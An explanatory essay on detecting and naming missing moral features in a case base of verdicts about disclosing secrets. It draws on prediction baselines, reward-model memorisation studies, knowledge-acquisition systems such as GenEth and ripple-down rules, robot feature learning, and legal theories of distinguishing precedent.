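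A face also shows recorded facts such as sex and approximate age, so those percentages don't isolate what the photographs add. A fairer test compares a model with and without the new information. A model using sex, age, race, skin tone and ratings of four traits, such as trustworthiness, had an AUC of 0.586. Adding the photograph model's prediction raised it to 0.633.

To find out what the photograph model had learned, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered artificial faces to raise or lower its predictions and asked people to describe the difference. According to a summary published by Chicago Booth, 54 people each examined 50 pairs, and nearly 40% of them mentioned grooming.

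When the two faces were equally well-groomed, people pointed to a second difference, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter.

By law, these decisions should depend on the defendant's risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the effect of the defendant's face reflects judges' mistakes, so a feature that predicts verdicts may not be one that ought to count. Their models also lacked the police narrative and everything people said in court, which may explain some of the variation the models couldn't predict.

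### Comparing written accounts with recorded features

For the secrets, the extra information is in the written accounts. The maintainers can test whether it matters as follows:

1. Remove anything from the accounts that could reveal the verdict, such as a labeller's comments, a batch number or an edit made after the judgment.
2. Divide the cases into training and test sets, with all versions of the same story in one set. Put some cases aside for a single final check.
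3. Train a baseline model on the recorded features and the labeller's identity.
4. Train a second model on the same information plus the full account.
5. Compare their predictions on the test cases.
6. Shuffle the verdicts among cases with the same profile and labeller, then repeat the comparison many times to see how large a gain chance can produce.

The second step prevents leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Ludwig and Mullainathan kept all of a person's arrests in the same set, so that their model couldn't do well by recognising a face. Trying many models on the same test data can also make the results look too good, so they left 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the article, and their main findings held up on those cases.

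Language models bring another risk of leakage, because the verdicts in a public case base may be in the model's original training data. The maintainers can guard against this by using new, unpublished accounts.

The baseline must include the labeller's identity because a model can sometimes infer from an account who judged it. Suppose the strict labellers from the earlier example, who called all 80 of their cases "wrong", judged all the workplace stories and no others. A model could then answer "wrong" for workplace stories and "permissible" for everything else, and get those 80 cases and all 240 "permissible" ones right (80% of the total). It would score well above the 60% from always answering "permissible" without having learned anything about imminence.

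A baseline that includes the labeller's identity also gets 80%, so the shortcut no longer looks like a gain. If the account shows whether the harm is imminent, the second model can get the other 80 cases right.

With real data the gain will be smaller. Suppose the second model corrects 50 of the baseline's mistakes and makes 10 new ones. If corrections and new mistakes were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur less than once in ten million tries. The shuffled verdicts are a more reliable check, because predictions from the same trained model aren't fully independent.

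### How large a gain to expect

Repeat verdicts show how accurate a model could be. If two labellers agree on 82% of the {H, P} cases, and each errs equally often in both directions, even a perfect model can match only 90% of the verdicts. Always answering "permissible" matches 60%, so the largest possible gain is 30 points, and a model with 75% accuracy achieves half of it.

Sometimes the verdicts contain almost nothing for a better model to predict. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) examined people's preferences between recordings of artificial speech. For four commercial systems, the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair of recordings into two groups. The groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They agreed 81% of the time in an older collection with more obvious flaws in the audio.

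If the accounts don't improve the predictions, the maintainers still can't conclude that the verdicts are noise. Four hundred cases may be too few for the model to learn the pattern, or the accounts may leave out the relevant fact. If labellers agree far more often than chance would produce and the model still can't predict their verdicts, it is probably missing something that people notice.

A gain isn't proof of a moral feature either, since a model can also learn to predict misreadings that labellers share.

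### Evidence from preference data and reward models

Several recent projects have made similar comparisons with human preferences. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) predicts which of two replies persuaded the person who wrote an online post. Readable features that a language model drew from the data predicted unseen choices about as well as the best methods tested. When readable features do that well, a simple model using them may miss little useful information in the text. Features that the language model proposed without seeing the data did well in small numbers, but adding more soon stopped helping. A list of moral factors written before reading the cases may have the same weakness.

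*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) starts with a reward model that reads only the text and measures how much its AUC changes when structured features are added. The maintainers of the secrets system need the reverse comparison, which can show whether the text helps a model that already has the features.

Labeller identity matters in these data too. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for extracting readable features from preference data without choosing them in advance. On one dataset, giving each labeller separate weights for the more subjective features improved the predictions. Preferences also varied by dataset. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while labellers in two other datasets disliked them.

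Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, show how easily a model can learn from the way a dataset was put together. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of two preference datasets, then compared how well it did on each pair of answers with and without that pair in the training data. They kept each user's choices together when dividing the data to prevent leakage.

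In one dataset, 21 chatbots had written the answers. The reward model never received their names, but the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which chatbot had written an answer. It had apparently learned to recognise the chatbots' styles and favour the ones people usually preferred. When someone preferred an answer from a less popular chatbot, the model often got that choice wrong unless it had trained on that comparison.

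In the other dataset, the reward model did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. They didn't differ from the other users in their English or in the topics they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which was meant to include more people with less education.

The maintainers should therefore also record when each labeller joined, who wrote each account and which instructions the labeller followed, and add these to the baseline. If the written account still improves the predictions, the most useful cases to read next are those where the text model is right and the baseline is wrong.

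## Finding the feature that separates the cases

Repeat verdicts and better predictions can show that a feature is missing, but someone still has to name it. The usual way is to show a person two conflicting cases side by side and ask how the cases differ. Programs have prompted experts with this question since the 1980s, and researchers now also ask crowds, people who use robots, and language models.

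### GenEth's two repairs

GenEth, the program that works out moral principles with ethicists, starts with no list of moral features. The ethicists supply the features as they enter cases. GenEth's predecessor, *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), was designed for health care workers and took its duties from a standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

Anderson and Anderson represent a feature as a whole number, positive if an action has the property and negative if it doesn't. Each feature comes with a duty to maximise it (respect for autonomy, say) or minimise it (harm, say). The program stores each case, a comparison of two actions, as the better action's score on each duty minus the worse action's.

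In the driving examples, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The first three duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order. In case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicists prefer to leave the driver in charge, so the program subtracts the first set of scores from the second and stores (0, 0, 2). In case 2, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The program stores this case as (0, 2, −2).

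A principle is a set of alternatives, each setting minimum values for these differences. GenEth begins with a principle that accepts every comparison. It then raises the minimums until the principle rejects every reversed case, such as (0, 0, −2), and adds another alternative whenever this would exclude a case the principle should accept. After two cases, an action is preferable under the principle if it scores at least 1 point higher on lane-keeping, or no more than 1 point lower on each of lane-keeping and autonomy.

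If two cases have the same differences but opposite verdicts, no principle based only on those differences can give both verdicts, so ethicists who stand by both must add a feature or widen a scale.

Case 4 can illustrate both repairs. A bale of hay lies in the lane, the driver can't change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The driver starts to brake, and the ethicists say the car should take control. Suppose someone enters this case right after case 2, with each score limited to 1 or −1. There is a collision either way, so both actions score −1 for preventing collisions. The actions differ only in autonomy, so the scores for taking control minus those for leaving the driver in charge are (0, 0, −2). Case 1 has the same difference, but taking control was wrong there.

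Widening the collision scale to two degrees of severity removes the contradiction. Leaving the driver in charge now scores −2 and taking control scores −1, so case 4 becomes (1, 0, −2). Adding a feature for preventing imminent harm to people also works, because taking control scores better on that feature. The two repairs lead to different decisions later, since with only the wider scale, the car would take over to avoid a worse crash even if nobody could get hurt.

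Anderson and Anderson both add a feature and widen scales. Case 3, about a driver speeding to hospital, introduced imminent harm, and for case 4 the ethicist widened the scales for harm and collisions from 1 to 2. In the order presented, none of their six cases contradicts an earlier one, so the example explains the contradiction rule but doesn't show an ethicist using it.

The principle from all six cases has five alternative conditions. An action is preferable if it does better on staying in lane, for instance, or on preventing imminent harm. When the car could swerve out of its lane to avoid a person, each action is therefore preferable to the other, because swerving prevents harm and not swerving keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

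The test of GenEth covered four areas: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

This was a fairly easy test, since about 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had learned from. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer, while the other four agreed 85% of the time (95 of 112). Their 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on each, so they must have split evenly on six of the 28 questions.

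The questions also asked only which action was better, so agreement doesn't show that the ethicists would have chosen the same features. Anderson and Anderson suggest rewording the questions to point more clearly to the features involved. That would probably raise the score, but it would also tell the ethicists what to look for.

### Comparing a new case with a stored one

Ripple-down rules are an older method of the same kind. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces them to the difficulty of maintaining Garvan ES1, a 1980s program that added comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Their inventors held that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the context. So the expert never has to state a general rule, only a reason to treat one case differently from another.

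The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. When the program gets a new case wrong, the expert gives the right answer and picks a feature that separates the new case from the cornerstone. The program then adds an exception and leaves the old rule in place.

Richards illustrates this with animals. The first case is a frog, and the expert's rule is that an animal that croaks is a frog. A later case is a toad, which also croaks, so the program classifies it as a frog. The toad's record lists black spots and short back legs, and the frog's lists neither. The expert picks one of these features to separate the two cases. If the expert picks short back legs, the program will classify later croaking animals that have them as toads.

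In the commercial version sold by PKS, the user sees every cornerstone case that a new rule might change. The user protects a cornerstone case by adding a condition that is true of the new case and false of the cornerstone case. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules* lecture slides describe stricter versions in which the expert must separate the new case from several past cases, or from all of them.

Richards reports that laboratories had used the commercial system on about 30 million patient reports, and that adding a rule took an expert about a minute even when the system already had thousands of rules. Early programs showed the expert a list of all the differences between the two cases. Many later programs dropped the list because it was too long to review.

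However, the expert can only pick a feature that is already in the records. Two secrets with the profile {H, P} have no recorded difference, so someone would first have to add a new entry to the form. The program also accepts irrelevant differences, such as the day of the week if the form recorded it.

Protos, a program that learned to diagnose hearing disorders, gives the expert more chances to mention something new. Bareiss, Porter and Murray (1989), in *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases*, describe how it classifies a patient by finding a similar past case and explaining the match. If the expert rejects the diagnosis, Protos asks about three things:

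1. whether its explanation of the match is sound
2. whether any unmatched features of the new case rule out the diagnosis
3. whether any further features separate the two cases.

In one session, Protos matched a new patient to an earlier patient with normal hearing. The new patient had all eight of the earlier patient's features and three others: a mild hearing loss, a notch at 4 kHz in the hearing test and a history of noise exposure. The expert rejected the match, said that all three features were incompatible with normal hearing, and had nothing further to add. The correct diagnosis was damage from noise. Protos stored the patient as its first example of that disorder and connected it to the normal case with a "difference link" that listed the three features.

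After 200 training cases, Protos diagnosed all 26 test cases correctly, but the test was small. A program with a 10% error rate would get all 26 right about 6% of the time. The test cases also covered only 6 of the 24 diagnoses Protos had learned. Protos showed the expert an average of 1.1 matches per test case, so the expert may have rejected its first suggestion a few times.

| | GenEth | Ripple-down rules | Protos |
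|---|---|---|---|
| When the expert has to step in | Two cases have the same scores and opposite verdicts | The program gets a new case wrong | The program matches a new case to the wrong past case |
| What the expert supplies | A new feature or a wider scale | One recorded feature that differs | A check of the match, and any features that separate the cases |
| If the two profiles are identical | The expert must change the list of features | There is nothing to pick | The expert can name something new |
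| What the program learns | A principle that fits every case | An exception to one rule | A link between two cases |

For the secrets cases, GenEth's rule is the most useful because it applies to identical profiles and requires a decision about the list of features. But the rule assumes that both verdicts are correct. If one is a mistake, the ethicists will be looking for a difference that doesn't exist. Anderson and Anderson avoid much of this problem by using only verdicts that ethicists agree on. The maintainers of the secrets system would have to collect more verdicts to do the same for most of their cases.

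### Asking people for the missing context

Missing features are also a problem for robots that learn from people. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table, and someone pushes the arm away from a laptop. If the robot tracks only its height above the table and the angle of the cup, it can't learn from the push to keep away from the laptop.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, developed a way for the robot to notice this. The robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. Its confidence that those features explain the push is proportional to

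1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²).

The robot's confidence is 1/8 if the person pushed with a force of 3 where 1 would have done, and nearly 5 if the force was 1.1. When confidence falls below a set threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. This check has the same weakness as a conflict between verdicts, because a clumsy push can look like a push about a feature the robot doesn't know.

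To teach the feature, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. The person doesn't have to give any numbers, but each position should have less of the feature than the one before. A movement through 10 positions then gives 45 ordered pairs. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) introduced this kind of lesson earlier as an alternative to asking for more demonstrations of the whole task.

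Four such movements from an expert were enough for the robot to learn distance from the table or the laptop well. It learned only a rough version of a more complex feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects. Beginners could also teach usable features in a simulation, though the benefits for the robot's later behaviour were less clear.

Once someone has suggested a feature, the maintainers of the secrets system can ask people to rank accounts by it. People may find it hard to rate the urgency of a harm from 1 to 10, but they can sort accounts from most to least urgent, and that order is enough to make urgency a dimension.

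More recent work on robots mostly clarifies features that are already on a list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the fact that people who care about a feature keep it nearly the same in every demonstration. Its robot finds features that vary widely, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that deal with them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which behaviours a person should compare, and assumes that someone has already supplied the candidate features. Neither approach would find imminence if nobody had listed it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes closer, since it lets people's spoken or written corrections change which features the robot uses, then learns from demonstrations how much each matters.

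In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people say which features led them to prefer one example to another. The method also learns from the features they don't mention. If someone says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape, its weight probably doesn't matter to them.

For moral cases, the closest equivalent is a system that asks for more context. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find questions whose answers could change a moral verdict. If someone offers a person a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a more useful question than "When did you offer it?" because the person might be a colleague or a toddler.

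During training, the program writes a question about a situation, and a second model writes two answers, one meant to strengthen the usual verdict and one meant to weaken it. Delphi, the system trained on crowd verdicts, then judges the situation with each answer added, giving probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good". The question earns a higher reward the further apart the two sets of probabilities are.

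People then judged the questions for 500 new situations. They could think of both a strengthening and a weakening answer for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for a program that always asked a "why" question and 30% to 35% for four other methods. So asking a labeller "why?" is a reasonable start, though a question written for the specific case does somewhat better.

Changes in Delphi's verdict poorly predicted which method people would prefer. One method wrote many questions and kept the one that affected Delphi's verdict most. Its answers changed the verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. The maintainers should therefore be careful about treating a change in a model's verdict as proof that a feature matters to people.

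The project also shows how much people's questions about the same situation vary. Pyatkin and colleagues had five people each write a question about each of 6,425 situations. Two or more people wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations, but much of the variety was in the wording. For example, three of the five people asked in different ways whether the service had been good when someone tipped well. Anyone who collects such questions has to group them by meaning before counting them.

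### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can read far more pairs of answers than a person can. The simplest approach is to show it two chatbot answers, tell it which one a person preferred, and ask why. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) does this with a fixed list of possible reasons. The list makes the replies easy to count, but it rules out any reason its designers didn't think of.

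Other methods do not fix the list in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) turns a set of preferences into a short list of readable principles. A language model then tries to reproduce the preferences from the principles alone, which tests whether the principles capture what people chose.

Movva and colleagues identify how paired answers differ before they look at which ones people preferred. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to a typical pair. For each kind, a language model reads five strong examples and describes how the two answers differ. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the network's. Finally, they check which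 differences predict people's choices.

Having a model describe how the cases differ before it sees the verdicts helps in finding a missing moral feature, because the model can't adapt its description to the verdicts. A model that already knows the verdicts can nearly always come up with a reason for them, as the models in *EVADE* did when they defended almost every label.

On average across seven datasets, the readable features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. To check the features against people's own reasons, Movva and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons in which labellers had explained their choice. The explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4% of comparisons, while four features chosen at random from the inactive ones matched 33.3% of the time. The method therefore detects something real, but the matches with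 inactive features show that a general description can easily seem to fit.

Movva and colleagues warn that the features may not have caused the choices. Developers also wouldn't want to reward some of these features. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the preferred answers were often toxic. Other differences may be matters of taste. Two people who reviewed 50 LMArena comparisons for *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

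A pattern can also fit the data by accident. *Masked IRL* (2025) found that a robot's reward model could learn such patterns when it received a person's instruction just as an extra input. The model usually did better when a language model first marked which parts of the situation the instruction was about. Accidental patterns are a serious risk for the secrets too, because there are only 400 accounts, so the list of candidates should include a language model's descriptions as well as people's.

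### Naming the feature in the 400 cases

The maintainers can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. Choose the most similar pair of cases with conflicting verdicts.
2. Ask several people what differs between them.
3. Write a definition of the most promising answer, and have someone code it on all the cases without seeing the verdicts.
4. Rerun the earlier checks. If too many conflicts remain, repeat the procedure with a pair that still conflicts.

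Each of the 38,400 conflicting pairs is one of Meek's invalidation sets, and the two cases in each pair match on the recorded features. The maintainers therefore have to judge similarity from the written accounts. A program can rank the pairs by how similar their accounts are, and a person can choose a pair to compare from the top of the list. Similar accounts are easier to compare because they contain fewer irrelevant differences.

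Some pairs will be misleading. Suppose imminence decides whether a disclosure is permissible, and labellers err 10% of the time. Then in 79% of pairs, the harm judged "permissible" is imminent and the one judged "wrong" is distant. In the other 21%, at least one verdict is mistaken, and the two harms usually don't differ in imminence. If the maintainers use only cases where two labellers gave the same verdict, the 79% rises to 97%. Using several pairs, perhaps ten, further reduces the risk of being misled.

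Suppose two similar accounts get conflicting verdicts, and we ask what differs between them. In the first, a man makes his sister promise to keep quiet, then tells her he will burn down a warehouse that night. She warns the owner, and the verdict is "permissible". In the second, a man tells his sister under the same promise that he will burn down a garage in the spring. She also warns the owner, but the verdict is "wrong".

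Readers should first list the differences between the cases without knowing the verdicts. They can then see the verdicts and say which difference might explain them. The question should be open. Pyatkin and colleagues discouraged yes-or-no questions because they can suggest the answer, as "does it matter that the fire is tonight?" would.

For this pair, readers might mention the type of building, the date, and whether the sister had time to talk her brother out of it. The last two are related but should be listed as separate candidates, because a harm could be months away with nobody able to reach the person planning it, or hours away and easy to stop quietly. If most of the answers across the ten pairs are about timing, the maintainers can try timing first.

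The feature's definition must be clear enough for someone else to apply, for example "the harm will happen within three days unless someone acts". Two readers who haven't seen the verdicts then code every account as "yes", "no" or "not stated", and discuss any disagreements. They should also code the cases with other profiles, because imminence may matter there too.

In the running example, the readers find that the harm is imminent in 250 of the 400 cases and not in the other 150.

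| Cases | Number | "Permissible" | "Wrong" | Verdicts the best rule can't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All {H, P} cases, before coding | 400 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| Harm is imminent | 250 | 225 | 25 | 25 |
| Harm is not imminent | 150 | 15 | 135 | 15 |

The best rule now labels cases "permissible" when the harm is imminent and "wrong" when it isn't. The number of verdicts it can't fit falls from 160 to 40. Dividing the cases into more groups wouldn't by itself produce this drop. If someone split the 400 cases at random into groups of 250 and 150, "permissible" would nearly always be the majority verdict in both, and the best rule would still fail to fit 160 verdicts.

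Careless coding would hide part of the improvement. If the readers got imminence wrong in a random 5% of cases, the rule would fail to fit about 56 verdicts instead of 40.

When the maintainers rerun the checks, the number of conflicting pairs with the same profile falls from 38,400 to 7,650. If they treat imminence as a factor in favour of revealing the secret, the result model yields another 375 conflicts, in which someone approved of a disclosure about a distant harm and someone condemned one about an imminent harm. Either way, at least 40 verdicts would have to be removed to make the rest consistent.

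The repeat verdicts show whether another feature is still missing. Before the coding, two labellers agreed on 82% of the cases, compared with the 52% expected by chance. Within each new group, 90% of the verdicts are the same, so chance alone would now produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). If agreement in each group is 82%, there is no sign of another feature that affects all the labellers. Agreement of, say, 88% would be a reason to choose another pair from within one of the groups.

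The maintainers can also add imminence to the baseline model and see whether the full accounts still improve its predictions. If they do, the accounts contain something else that predicts the verdicts. But each yes-or-no feature they add doubles the number of possible profiles. A fifth feature raises it from 16 to 32, which leaves fewer cases in each profile and makes later conflicts harder to find.

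A drop from 160 to 40 shows that imminence correlates with the verdicts, but separate tests are needed to decide whether it ought to count. In the meantime, it is worth giving the 40 remaining cases to another labeller. If the original verdicts were accidental errors, the new labeller should agree with the rule in about 36 of them.

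## Deciding whether a proposed distinction should count

Recording imminence reduced the number of verdicts the best rule can't fit from 160 to 40. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because any two real cases differ in something, and a long enough list of worthless features would also remove the conflicts. Judges have the same problem. In a speech on precedent, Lord Leggatt said that a judge without precedents would do whatever seemed right. He then asked what following a past decision can involve, given that the facts of every case are different.

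### How irrelevant features make conflicts disappear

Suppose someone adds 20 yes-or-no features with no moral importance, such as whether the account mentions a dog, and each is present in a random half of the cases. The chance that two randomly chosen cases match on all 20 is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576). The 400 secrets with the profile {H, P} contain 38,400 conflicting pairs, so we'd expect an average of about 0.04 conflicting pairs to still match on every feature. If each feature were present in only 10% of cases, we'd expect about 725.

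Eight such features can divide the 400 cases into 256 groups, averaging fewer than two cases each. A rule that copies the majority verdict in each group would fit about 80% of the verdicts, up from 60%. But it would overfit, getting only about 55% of new cases right, which is worse than answering "permissible" every time.

A long list of good features also makes precedents easy to avoid, as Bench-Capon complains about the 26 trade-secret factors. The plaintiff won *Mason* with three factors in his favour and two against. Under the result model, *Mason* settles a later case only if its plaintiff has the same three factors and its defendant has none beyond the same two. One in 16,384 of the 2²⁶ possible descriptions qualifies. If the court's reason had been the security measures alone, the reason model would raise the fraction to one in 4,096. Real cases don't spread evenly over the possible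 descriptions, so these fractions only roughly indicate how often a precedent applies.

### How courts limit distinguishing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example in which a trustee, who looks after property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it away. The court orders the recipient to return the property because they received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep the property, although the earlier ruling seems to cover the case.

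According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the later court is narrowing a rule. The narrowed rule must keep all the old rule's conditions and add to them, and it must support the same result in the earlier case. An exception for recipients who have relied on the gift meets both requirements, but one for recipients who acted in good faith fails the second, because the recipient in the earlier case acted in good faith and still lost.

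According to the encyclopedia, this account is odd because it lets a lower court narrow a higher court's rules whenever it finds a suitable difference, even though it can't overrule the higher court. It is unclear why anyone would design such a power. Lawyers also don't usually think that distinguishing a case changes the law.

Grant Lamond's rival account avoids the oddity by treating a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons in one set of facts. The court's stated reason outweighed the opposing reasons in that case. Later courts must accept this, but they can decide differently if a new fact changes the balance. They can't rely on a fact already present in the earlier case, even one the ruling left out, because that would imply the earlier court got the balance wrong.

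A court that dislikes a precedent might seize on a trivial difference, for instance that the new case concerns land and the old one concerned jewellery. Lamond argues that such a difference isn't enough, because it must provide a better case against the earlier result than the earlier facts did. The legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

Horty developed the reason model from Lamond's idea and proved that it allows exactly the same decisions as Raz's conditions. An example shows why. In the earlier case, {H, P}, the labeller permitted the disclosure because of the harm (H), despite the promise (P). A later labeller wants to answer "wrong" in {H, P, S}, where the information is also intimate (S).

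| Reason for "wrong" | Exception to the rule "H permits disclosure" | Does the narrowed rule still permit the earlier disclosure? | New ranking | Consistent with H above P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Unless the information is intimate | Yes | S above H | Yes |
| P and S | Unless it is intimate and there was a promise | Yes | P and S together above H | Yes |
| P | Unless there was a promise | No | P above H | No |

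An exception overturns the earlier result when everything the later labeller gave as a reason was already present in the earlier case. The two rankings contradict each other under the same condition.

McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that the core of Lamond's own account also gives the same results as Raz's. But Horty and Bench-Capon, in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, see a difference when facts are combined. They read Lamond as keeping a list of the facts that have failed to defeat a reason. If reason H has outweighed fact P in one case and fact S in another, both P and S go on the list. They object that P and S together might still defeat H, a possibility their own ranking of sets of factors leaves open.

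### When the earlier record is silent

These limits depend on someone knowing the facts of the earlier case. A missing feature is absent from the records, so the limits may not restrict it at all. If the secrets system treats a blank entry as "no", the exception "unless the harm is distant" fits every past "permissible" verdict, because no past case has "distant" in its profile. The exception "unless it was a Tuesday" fits for the same reason, and Raz's second condition would allow both.

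Lamond's version is more helpful here because it concerns the facts of the earlier case, whether or not the ruling mentions them, so the maintainers have to reread the accounts. Suppose the case base also has 20 "permissible" verdicts under {H, A, P}, and the maintainers find that the harm is imminent in 12 accounts, distant in 3 and undated in 5. An exception for distant harms would contradict between 3 and 8 of those verdicts. The original labellers may be able to narrow that range by saying what they had assumed about the undated harms.

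If the legal limits were applied strictly, imminence would not count as a distinction for the 400 secrets, because labellers permitted 15 disclosures about distant harms and an exception for distant harms doesn't support those results. A court would have to find another difference in the 15 cases or, if it had the power, overrule them.

The maintainers don't have to be so strict, because a labeller's verdict doesn't have the authority of a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the way someone reached it is good evidence that it is correct, and practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is. Later courts may have to follow a decision with practical authority even when it was wrong. A labeller who calls a disclosure "wrong" doesn't make it wrong, so moral verdicts have at most theoretical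 authority. The maintainers can therefore accept a distinction that contradicts a few verdicts, provided they keep count of how many it contradicts.

They also have to decide how broadly to state the distinction. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable. The ruling might cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if its maker was careless. "Imminent" can also be read more or less broadly. It could mean that the harm will happen within three days, before the secret-keeper can talk the other person out of it, or before anyone else can step in. These definitions may give the same result in most of the 400 cases but different results in the next one.

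A distinction can also be a strict requirement or one consideration among several. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) describes a California court's guidelines for claims of emotional injury, which at least one other court read as factors to weigh rather than conditions every claim must meet. If the secrets system required imminence, it would forbid a warning about a massacre planned for next month. If imminence were a factor, the distant date would weaken the case for a warning, but the scale of the harm could make up for it.

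### Testing the distinction on new verdicts

The verdicts that suggested imminence can't also confirm it, so the maintainers need cases that weren't used in the search. They could gather 100 new {H, P} accounts, have readers code the timing, and compare the rule's answers with new verdicts. If imminence matches the verdicts as closely as it seemed to, the rule should agree with about 90 of them. A feature that fitted the old cases by luck would do no better than always answering "permissible", which should agree with about 60.

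If there are no spare cases, the maintainers have to allow for the number of features they tried. Suppose labellers permitted 70 of 140 disclosures between colleagues (50%) and 170 of the other 260 (65%). For a single feature chosen in advance, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. But if the maintainers had tried 100 irrelevant features, at least one would show such a gap about 24% of the time.

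The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tried, giving 0.05% for 100 features. The colleagues feature fails this test, but imminence passes easily because a gap between 90% and 10% in 400 cases would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even in a billion attempts. The count has to include every candidate that anyone checked against the verdicts, even a language model's suggestions that were quickly discarded. When candidates overlap heavily, this correction is stricter than necessary. The maintainers can instead shuffle the verdicts and repeat the whole search to see how good the best feature looks when only chance connects features to verdicts.

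A feature can pass both checks merely because it tends to occur with the one that matters. In the accounts, the harms due tonight may also be the ones nobody else can prevent. To separate the two features, the maintainers can write new stories in matched versions and show them to new labellers. Each labeller should see only one version of a story, since comparing versions would reveal which detail the researchers care about.

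Here each story has four versions, with invented results for 100 verdicts on each.

| "Permissible" verdicts | Harm due tonight | Harm due in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can prevent it | 90% | 85% |
| Someone could talk him out of it | 15% | 10% |

Timing changes the verdicts by 5 points, which could easily be chance, while the lack of an alternative changes them by 75. With results like these, imminence would have predicted the original verdicts only because imminent harms usually left no other option. A system that had learned "imminent" would then misjudge cases where the harm was months away and nobody else could stop it.

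Changing one detail without changing others is difficult. For example, a plan for six months' time may seem less serious than a plan for tonight, because people change their minds. The writers can state in both versions that the man is certain to go through with it. They should also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as turning the warehouse into a garage, to see how much the verdicts change anyway.

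### The additive fallacy

Philosophers have long used matched pairs to argue about what matters morally. James Rachels gave the best-known example in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

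Another pair of cases gives the opposite result. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, a mountain rescuer is driving two people to hospital and sees a boulder rolling towards a third, Charlie, who is trapped. The two would die if the rescuer stopped to help Charlie, so it is permissible to drive on. In the second version, the boulder blocks the road, and the only way past is to push it onto Charlie, which is not permissible. In both versions either two people die or one does, but the rescuer kills someone only in the second.

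Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, traces the problem to the assumption that a feature makes the same difference wherever it appears, as if an act's moral status were a sum. Reasons might combine differently, for example by multiplication. Suppose the case for giving a warning depends on the severity of the harm multiplied by the chance that the warning will work. Severity then matters a great deal in most stories. But if one story involves a murder and the other a broken arm, and nobody would believe the warning in either, both get the same verdict because the chance of success is zero.

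This affects the maintainers' tests. If the table above had shown 90% in the top left and 10% everywhere else, timing would have made an 80-point difference when nobody else could help and no difference when somebody could. A researcher whose stories all included a helpful friend would then have rejected timing altogether.

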